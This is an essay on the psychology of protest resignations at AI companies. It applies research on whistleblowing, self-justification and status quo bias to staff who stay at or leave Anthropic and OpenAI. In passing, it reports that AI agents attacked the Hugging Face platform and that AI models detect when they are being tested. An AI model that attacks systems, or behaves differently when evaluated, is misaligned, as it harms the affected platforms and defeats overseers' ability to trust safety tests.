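Other researchers started with people who were looking for help. Joyce Rothschild explained in Down To Earth's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* that her study of 394 whistleblowers began with the telephone numbers of nearly 1,000 people who had called a support line. Every caller she reached agreed to talk, but people whose employers had thanked them and fixed the problem had no reason to call. Don Soeken, who has counselled whistleblowers, told Brunwasser (2014) that virtually all the people in his survey would blow the whistle again, although one in five were without a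 job.

A figure like 85 per cent, or "virtually all", could arise because speaking out was usually the right decision, because people talk themselves into being content with a decision they can't undo, or because those who regret it don't answer surveys. Suppose half of 1,000 whistleblowers are glad and half regret it, and 60 per cent of the glad ones reply but only 15 per cent of the others. The researcher gets 300 glad answers and 75 regretful ones, and reports that 80 per cent would do it again. Levitt's surveys had a milder version of this problem.

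The question is also ambiguous, since a leaver who says yes may mean that resigning worked or only that she couldn't have lived with keeping quiet.

The gap between 85 and 95 per cent is little help in judging how much self-justification affected the answers. If people justified a decision more the more they had suffered for it, those who faced retaliation might be expected to give the higher figure, but they gave the lower one. Retaliation is also a good reason for regret, though, so self-justification may still have raised their figure from, say, 70 to 85 per cent, and we couldn't tell from these results.

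A better survey would compare whistleblowers whose allegations an investigation upheld with those whose allegations it rejected. If both groups were equally willing to blow the whistle again, that willingness would be very little evidence of good judgement. The survey could also ask people who saw misconduct and kept quiet whether they would keep quiet again. If 85 per cent said yes, the whistleblowers' 85 per cent would be much less impressive.

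Even then, the results would apply only loosely to protest resignations, because most people these surveys count as reporting misconduct told someone at work, and many presumably kept their jobs. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports from a supplement to the 2011 survey that just 2 per cent of employees started by reporting outside the company and never told their employer.

### What to check first

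Documents are the best evidence, because they usually date from before the dispute and the leaver's memory can't have changed them. If the OpenAI agreements had not become public, for example, people would have had to choose between the word of former employees and the word of the company. But whoever releases documents chooses which ones to release, so a listener should ask what is missing.

If there are no documents, the next best evidence is a specific fact that someone else can confirm, such as the date of a test or the names of the people at a meeting. "They released the model four days before the test ended" is far easier to check than "they ignored safety." Whoever confirms the fact needs to know it independently. In the custody case, Ward watched for witnesses who presented stories they had picked up from one another as their own experience. Two former employees who have spent a year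 on the same campaign may have merged their memories without noticing.

Confirmation from current employees is valuable because they have something to lose by giving it. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, joined Evan Hubinger in backing some of Coxon's claims. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This is strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because all three had worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments. A lack of confirmation is harder to interpret, because the story may be false or employees may be staying silent to keep their jobs.

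A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves some extra trust. For example, Coxon admitted to Axios that he had seen no such compromise on safety at Anthropic, and someone inventing a scandal is unlikely to have made that admission. But it can be hard to tell what a speaker's interest is. Marks and Hubinger warned of human extinction while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. That seems to go against their interest, but a cynic could argue that the warning would also attract investors by making the technology sound powerful.

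A leaver's motive alone is the weakest evidence of whether their account is true. If they are angry or have a book to sell, that is a reason to look harder for documents and witnesses. Wilson's rule fails because it treats motive as conclusive.

A financial sacrifice like Coxon's or Kokotajlo's counters the charge of greed and, as a costly signal, suggests that the person is sincere. But sincere people can still misremember the options they had and overestimate their foresight, and someone who has given up a fortune has a larger sacrifice to justify.

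### Disliking the messenger

Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true account because they dislike how self-righteous the person giving it seems. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied this dislike by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians. They chose vegetarians because most meat-eaters have eaten meat since childhood without much guilt, so any hostility would probably come from feeling judged.

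In their first study, 47 students who ate meat rated the morality of vegetarians and of other people on a seven-point scale, then rated both groups again as they thought vegetarians would. The students put vegetarians only 0.32 points above other people, but expected vegetarians to put themselves 2.89 points above, a gap about nine times as large. The students also wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47 per cent included at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

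A correlation can't show which came first, so the second study varied the order of the questions for 255 students. Some had to think about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on ten traits, and others gave the ratings first. Those who first thought about being judged gave harsher ratings, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was modest, but the students had received no new information about vegetarians.

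The same students were, if anything, slightly less supportive of eating meat than the others. Minson and Monin suggest that the students had already dealt with the threat by putting vegetarians down, so they had less need to defend their diet. The difference was only marginally significant until Minson and Monin adjusted for the ratings of vegetarians, so it needs more evidence. If it is real, people can come to dislike a critic while moving slightly towards the critic's view.

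An earlier experiment by Monin and two other colleagues is closer to a dispute at work. Participants had to pick a burglar from a set of suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only Black man. Some then learned about another participant who had refused to choose, calling the task "offensive". People who had not done the task liked the one who refused better than one who had gone along with it, but those who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the one who refused.

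If the same thing happens at AI companies, colleagues who stay will think worse of a leaver's character than outsiders do, because they take her resignation as an accusation. A journalist who asks them what she was like may hear that she was difficult and sanctimonious. They may be right, but they are not neutral judges. The journalist will learn more by asking whether the test she described took place.

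The reasons a leaver gives may also affect how people react to her. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019) reported in a conference poster, *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, that people liked a vegan less, and expected more reproach from her, when she gave reasons of duty than when she talked about consequences. This seems to conflict with Everett and colleagues' finding that people put more trust in someone who refuses to do harm. But the people in those experiments were judging a stranger's answer to an imaginary dilemma, and her answer did not condemn anything they did every day. A leaver who says "this work is wrong" may therefore impress the public but anger her former team.

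All these experiments measured how much people liked someone, and none asked whether a factual claim was true. Dislike probably makes people less willing to believe an accusation, but these results don't show by how much. Readers who find a leaver insufferable could ask themselves whether they would believe the same documents if an auditor had sent them.

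## Whether self-justification favours staying or leaving

An employee deciding whether to resign has to judge how much influence she has and what her exit would achieve, and she has a stake in both answers. In a 1995 study, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues showed how easily a stake can distort estimates. They gave students the papers from a case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned each student to represent one side in settlement talks. When students knew their side before reading the papers, the motorcyclist's side expected a judge to award about $18,500 more than the driver's side did, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus. The gap was about $7,000 when students learned their side only after reading.

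Because the students were assigned to sides at random, the two groups can't have started with different beliefs about the case. Their estimates moved toward the award they wanted, whether high or low, which fits the assumption that leavers and stayers are equally susceptible to bias. But employees know what they want before they see most of the evidence, and their wish to stay may be much stronger or weaker than their wish to leave.

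### Pressures to stay

Money is the most obvious pressure. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have $20 million. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had filed its registration statement with the US regulator by late October.

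Unvested equity matters most just before it vests, and companies usually hand it over in instalments, so the next vesting date is rarely far away. Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their equity to charity, and the company has matched such pledges. These employees may find it even harder to leave, because the money gives them an unselfish reason to stay. Once employees can sell their shares, though, leaving may become easier, since people who are already rich can afford to quit.

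In his resignation letter, which Gizmodo quoted, Mrinank Sharma wrote that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same difficulty "within myself".

People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 by asking people to make imaginary choices. In one, some people imagined being new graduates choosing among four university jobs, while others imagined already holding one of the four. Across the questions, more people generally chose an option when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions at Harvard, where new employees were more likely than established ones to choose recently introduced health plans.

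In 2021 Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions with about 300 Americans in each of two experiments. They found the bias in three of them, including the one about university jobs, but not in the one about a choice of car colour. Levitt's coin-tossers also made fewer changes in the first two months than they had predicted, but they had caught up by six months.

Preferring one's current job isn't always a mistake, because moving has downsides and people know their own workplace better than the alternatives. The same preference can also keep people out of AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, would have stayed outside them if he had kept his job at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he had worked for almost seven years. He left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*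 (2025).

Sunk costs are time or money that someone has already spent and can't get back. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment at a university theatre, where some buyers of season tickets paid $15 and others got an unexpected discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, but not reliably more in the second. Researchers in the Many Labs project later asked more than 6,000 people to imagine having a ticket to a football match on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were slightly more willing to go than those who imagined getting it free.

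An engineer who spent six years qualifying for her job could make the same mistake by treating those years as a reason to stay even if the job now does more harm than good. The theatre result suggests that the effect of one payment fades, but she adds to her investment every year she stays.

### Acting and failing to act

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented it but could itself kill. Many would not vaccinate a child unless the vaccine's risk of death was well below 10 in 10,000.

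Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later argued that the way Ritov and Baron asked the question had exaggerated the bias. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues combined 49 results on omission bias and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions.

Self-justification seems to favour staying, because resigning is an act and carrying on feels like doing nothing. An employee may blame herself more for leaving a safety team without its best member than for doing another year of harmful work. But she could instead see training a model as the act and leaving as refusing to do it. She might then blame herself too little for what a less careful successor does.

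Ritov and Baron separated omission bias from status quo bias in a 1992 paper. They found that people preferred to do nothing even when doing nothing would cause a change. An employee whose contract ends unless she signs a new one may therefore find it easier to leave than a colleague with a permanent job.

### Pressures to leave

Exhaustion makes further effort look useless, but anger may make people more optimistic. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that angry people judged risks more optimistically than fearful people did, apparently because anger made them feel more certain and more in control. An engineer who is furious about a release might therefore be too hopeful about what her resignation will achieve.

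She can also see how outsiders treat people who leave. By 13 September, according to paddo, Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 790,000 likes. A colleague who stays and gets a release delayed by a month will probably receive no public credit, since the company is unlikely to announce that it nearly went ahead.

### Defending the choice afterwards

Someone who resigns in protest has to defend one public act that she can't easily undo. Gilbert and Ebert's studies suggest that people grow more content with choices they can't reverse, so she may become more certain of her decision soon after she leaves. Someone who stays could still resign next month, which gives her less reason to make peace with her job. But she has to find a reason to stay each time the company does something she objects to.

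Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is closer to the stayer's situation. Business students divided an imaginary research budget between two parts of a company. Some had chosen which part got the previous round of money and then learned that it had done badly. They gave that part about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who read that someone else had made the bad choice gave it about $9 million. Later experiments had mixed results, and real managers, unlike the students, can lose their jobs over such decisions. Still, the experiment suggests that a stayer could respond to a failed attempt at influence by committing herself further.

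The contrast between one act and many is not always so sharp. A leaver who becomes a campaigner defends her decision in every interview, and a stayer who publicly explains why he stays also has a stated position to remain consistent with.

| | Favours staying | Favours leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Salary and unvested shares | Savings, or a good offer elsewhere |
| Other people | Friends at work | Admirers outside |
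| Feelings | Fear of regretting the move | Exhaustion and anger |
| The default | A permanent job and years already invested | A contract that is about to end |
| Which act seems to cause harm | Resigning | Doing the work |
| Justification afterwards | Repeated, mostly in private | Concentrated on one public act |

The number of entries on each side doesn't show how strong they are. But at a frontier AI company, the reasons on the left affect nearly everyone, while many employees are neither exhausted nor likely to interest a journalist. Among people with equally serious objections, mistaken staying is therefore probably more common than mistaken leaving. This judgement about how often each error happens doesn't show which one a particular person has made.

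### When a bias changes the decision

A simple model can show how large a bias has to be before it matters. Let e be the good an employee would do by leaving, s the good she would do by staying, and h the harm her work adds if she stays. Judged by outcomes alone, which ignores any wish for clean hands, she should leave if

e > s − h

Suppose e is 2, s is 3 and h is 2. Staying is then worth 1 and leaving is worth 2, so she should leave. If she doubles her estimate of s to 6 because she wants to keep her job, staying seems to be worth 4, so she stays, and the outcome is worse by 1 than if she had left.

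Suppose h is only 0.5 and the other values are the same. Staying is worth 2.5, so she should stay. If she doubles e to 4 because she wants to resign, she leaves, and the world loses 0.5.

Much smaller errors would also have led her to the wrong choice. When h is 2, she stays as soon as she puts s above 4, a third more than its true value. When h is 0.5, she leaves as soon as she puts e above 2.5, a quarter more than its true value. But if s were 10, she could double e and still correctly stay, so a biased person can still make the right choice.

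Small adjustments can also add up. If h is 2 and she raises her estimate of s by 5 per cent at each yearly review without new evidence, the estimate passes 4 after six reviews, though no single increase would have felt like self-deception. Nobody has measured how fast real stayers adjust their estimates.

The loss from each bias depends on how the job is changing. Suppose the three values are yearly amounts, with e at 2 and s at 3, and the models become more dangerous, so that h starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 a year. Leaving becomes the better choice in the third year. A stayer who estimates s at twice its true value waits until the ninth year to leave, and the world loses a total of 10.5. A leaver who overestimates e by the same factor leaves in the first year, and the world loses only 0.5.

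If h stays at 0.5 and s grows by 0.5 a year because the company promotes her, leaving early is the worse mistake. The loss is 0.5 in the first year, 1 in the second and a total of 18 over eight years, and she probably can't return to the job once she sees this. If she stays and doubles her estimate of s, the error does no damage, because staying was right.

### Who can discover the mistake

| Mistake | Evidence that could reveal it | Who can see the evidence |
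| --- | --- | --- |
| A stayer overrates her influence | Which of her requests the company granted | She and her managers |
| A stayer underrates the harm of her work | Incidents that investigators trace back to it | Colleagues and, much later, the public |
| A leaver overrates her exit | Whether anyone with power changed course because of it | Almost anyone |
| A leaver underrates what she could have done inside | What her successor achieves | People still at the company |

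Each person understands the option she took much better than the one she rejected. A leaver's overestimate of what her exit achieved is the most visible mistake, because she made her claim in public and journalists can check what followed. A stayer can overestimate her influence for ten years without outsiders knowing she ever asked for anything. Leavers will therefore tend to look more biased than stayers, even if both are wrong equally often.

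### Why AI disputes are hard to learn from

In many jobs, experience would eventually correct these errors, but evidence about AI risk arrives slowly and is ambiguous. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks the company has been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. If he is right, an employee who stays and treats Anthropic's better record as proof of her influence is taking credit for some of that luck. Coxon told Axios that AI models now detect when someone is testing them, which also makes a good test result harder to interpret.

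Years without a disaster reveal very little about how likely one was. If an employee thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent, a safe decade lowers the probability that the higher figure was correct only from 50 to about 48 per cent. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

Rivals make h especially hard to estimate. Suppose an engineer's work adds 2.5 units of harm, and someone else will do the job if she leaves. If the replacement would add 0.5, her contribution is 2, and with the values above she should leave. If the replacement would add 2, her contribution is 0.5 and she should stay. Her decision then depends on guessing how much harm the replacement would do, and she may never have met that person.

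Companies make the same guess about one another. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Bengio points out in his letter that each American company claims that it alone would deploy advanced AI morally, and they can't all be right. One of them might still behave much better than the others.

Some harms are also irreversible. Someone who stays can usually change her mind later, but that is worth little if her company first releases a system that nobody can control. This is a reason to decide early, but it doesn't always favour leaving, because it is equally a reason to want careful people involved when the company decides whether to release the system.

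### Hubinger, Coxon and Benton

Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. When Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend). His defence of his employer, as quoted by The Next Web, was that Anthropic "is trying its best". The outlet inferred that he considers the argument about competitors a good enough reason to keep working there, but he didn't say so in that reply.

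Hubinger has called Anthropic "very good" on an effective altruism forum and stressed that its founders' aims were explicitly altruistic. He added that readers should take into account that he works there. A sincere belief in the company's good intentions is a reason to stay, but a weaker one than evidence that he can change what the company does.

His job may provide some of that evidence, because he has led a team that tries to find mistakes in Anthropic's approach to safety. As Hubinger explained in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required an internal review, which gave critics on the staff a formal way to be heard. Outsiders would need to know how often such reviews changed a decision, and whether the team could question Anthropic's central belief that it should be building these models at all.

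Another Anthropic researcher, Marks, said he stays to work on safety because he hopes to make extinction less likely. In the same thread he wrote that developers continue partly because of commercial incentives, and that he had signed the July letter about pacing AI development. He has spoken up while staying, and what he wrote is not especially flattering to his employer.

Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, so his h was probably high, and he had little formal influence over safety. Hubinger's work is supposed to expose dangers, so his h may be lower and his s higher. Coxon could therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even if they held identical beliefs about the danger.

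Benton is a closer comparison to Hubinger, who was his manager at Anthropic. Benton left to evaluate AI systems at METR because he doubts that governments will restrain AI while only the companies can see what they are building. He seems to have put a higher value on e, since he had found a job outside Anthropic where he could work on that problem. He also vouched for Hubinger's sincerity, saying that Hubinger had worked on these risks for almost a decade, long before there was money in language models. That is good evidence that Hubinger means what he says about extinction, but it doesn't show whether he is right about his influence.

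In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, Coxon said he had discussed his decision with "many" colleagues and that most of them agreed about the risk. He thought they stayed because of fatalism, the "atmosphere of almost resignation" that Bengio quoted in his letter.

In the model, a fatalist can justify staying without exaggerating s. She sets e close to zero because she thinks nothing she does outside could matter, so even slightly useful work justifies staying. She may be right about e, since one person rarely stops a race. But if she is wrong, she will find it hard to notice, because she has no reason to look for opportunities outside.

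Coxon had just rejected his colleagues' choice, so he is not a neutral witness to their thinking. Benton described them more sympathetically, writing that many feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Coxon doesn't claim he was always wiser. He said the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" how badly things could go.

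### The bias blind spot

People see bias much more easily in others than in themselves, a tendency that the psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues named the bias blind spot in 2002. The researchers described eight biases to Stanford students, including self-serving explanations and the tendency to justify a choice after making it. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8.

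In another of their studies, students who had rated themselves above average then read that most people do this. Sixty-three per cent said their ratings were accurate, and another 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the studies in 2021, with 969 people in total, and found that people still saw themselves as less biased than others, by about a standard deviation.

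Pronin and Matthew Kugler later suggested a reason, which is that people judge whether others are biased by how they behave, but look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts. As Kunda described, motivated reasoning feels objective to the person doing it, so an employee who searches her conscience for bias will usually find nothing. This applies equally to someone who stays and checks whether she is there for the money, and to someone who leaves and checks whether she wants to be a hero.

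Learning about self-serving bias may not be enough to correct it. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague had some of their mock litigants read about the bias before making their estimates. The reading did not make their estimates less biased, but it made them more likely to expect bias from the other side. An employee who reads about the psychology of resignation could likewise get better at criticising her colleagues' reasoning without correcting her own.

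### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a more specific instruction in 1984. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Without instructions, people thought the study that supported their view was better done, and their views became more extreme. Asking them to be as fair and objective as possible, like a judge or juror, made no real difference. But the effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

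A similar exercise worked for people with money at stake. When Babcock and colleagues asked mock litigants to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' estimates fell from about $22,000 to about $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The study had only about 50 pairs, and nobody seems to have tried the exercise with people deciding whether to resign.

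A stayer could apply the instruction to the last three changes she asked for. If she would have taken three acceptances as proof of her influence, she should count three refusals as evidence that she has little, rather than decide afterwards that the requests were long shots. Someone who wants to leave could ask whether she would have trusted the company more if it had passed the safety test it failed. If a pass would have meant nothing to her, the failure shouldn't change her mind much either.

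### Conditions written in advance

People who choose their standards after seeing their options can choose ones that suit them. In a 2005 study, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had. When they committed to criteria before learning about the candidates, the preference for the man disappeared.

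An employee could do the same by writing down what would make her leave while she is still reasonably content. Critics of Anthropic have asked its staff to state such conditions publicly. A condition like "if they become reckless" would be useless, because she could always argue about whether it had been met. She might write that she will resign if the company releases a model before finishing a test it has promised, or if it has granted none of her requests by June.

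Someone who is already inclined to leave needs to write down what would make her stay. She might write in January that she would stay if her team got access to the unreleased models. If the company grants that access in March, she should either stay or explain what new fact changed her mind. Without a written record, she could easily decide that access had never been the real problem.

Writing a condition down doesn't guarantee that she will act on it. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found in 2000 that 83 per cent of the Cornell students in their study expected to buy a daffodil for charity, but only 43 per cent did. The students were more realistic about their peers, predicting that 56 per cent would buy one. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than buying a daffodil, so she should probably expect a larger gap between what she predicts and what she does. She could give a copy of her conditions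 to a friend who will remind her of them.

Conditions can also be wrong. The company might do something much worse that she didn't foresee, or miss a deadline for a good reason. A fixed date for reviewing the conditions would let her correct such mistakes without rewriting the list on the day it becomes inconvenient.

### Forecasts and advisers

As well as setting conditions for what she will do, she needs to check what she expects to happen. Someone who stays might predict a 70 per cent chance that the company will accept outside audits by the end of the year if she keeps pressing for them. Someone who leaves might predict a 70 per cent chance that at least one legislator will cite her evidence within six months.

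A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If there are no audits, the stayer's forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.7² = 0.49, and a colleague's forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.09. One result is mostly luck, so the stayer needs many forecasts to detect a bias.

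Even a long record can test only the path she takes, because she will never see the results of the other one. She can partly make up for this by writing down, before a colleague leaves, what she thinks his exit will achieve, and checking a year later. If her forecasts are always too pessimistic, she may be undervaluing her own exit too.

An adviser with no stake in the decision can help, but such people are scarce. Colleagues may feel accused if the person resigns, and campaigners may gain an ally. Disclosing an interest doesn't make an adviser neutral. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore, people advised others on the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive.

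People without a stake also make mistakes. Roger Buehler and two colleagues found in 1994 that students were too optimistic about how soon they would finish their own work, whereas observers were too pessimistic. An outsider may similarly underrate the influence of someone who stays, particularly if confidentiality prevents that person from describing what she has achieved.

She could reduce these problems by asking for separate estimates of e, s and h before she gives her own or says what she wants to do. Suppose she puts them at 2, 6 and 2 and plans to stay, and the adviser agrees about e and h but puts s at 3. His figures favour leaving, so they now only need to settle how much she has changed at the company so far.
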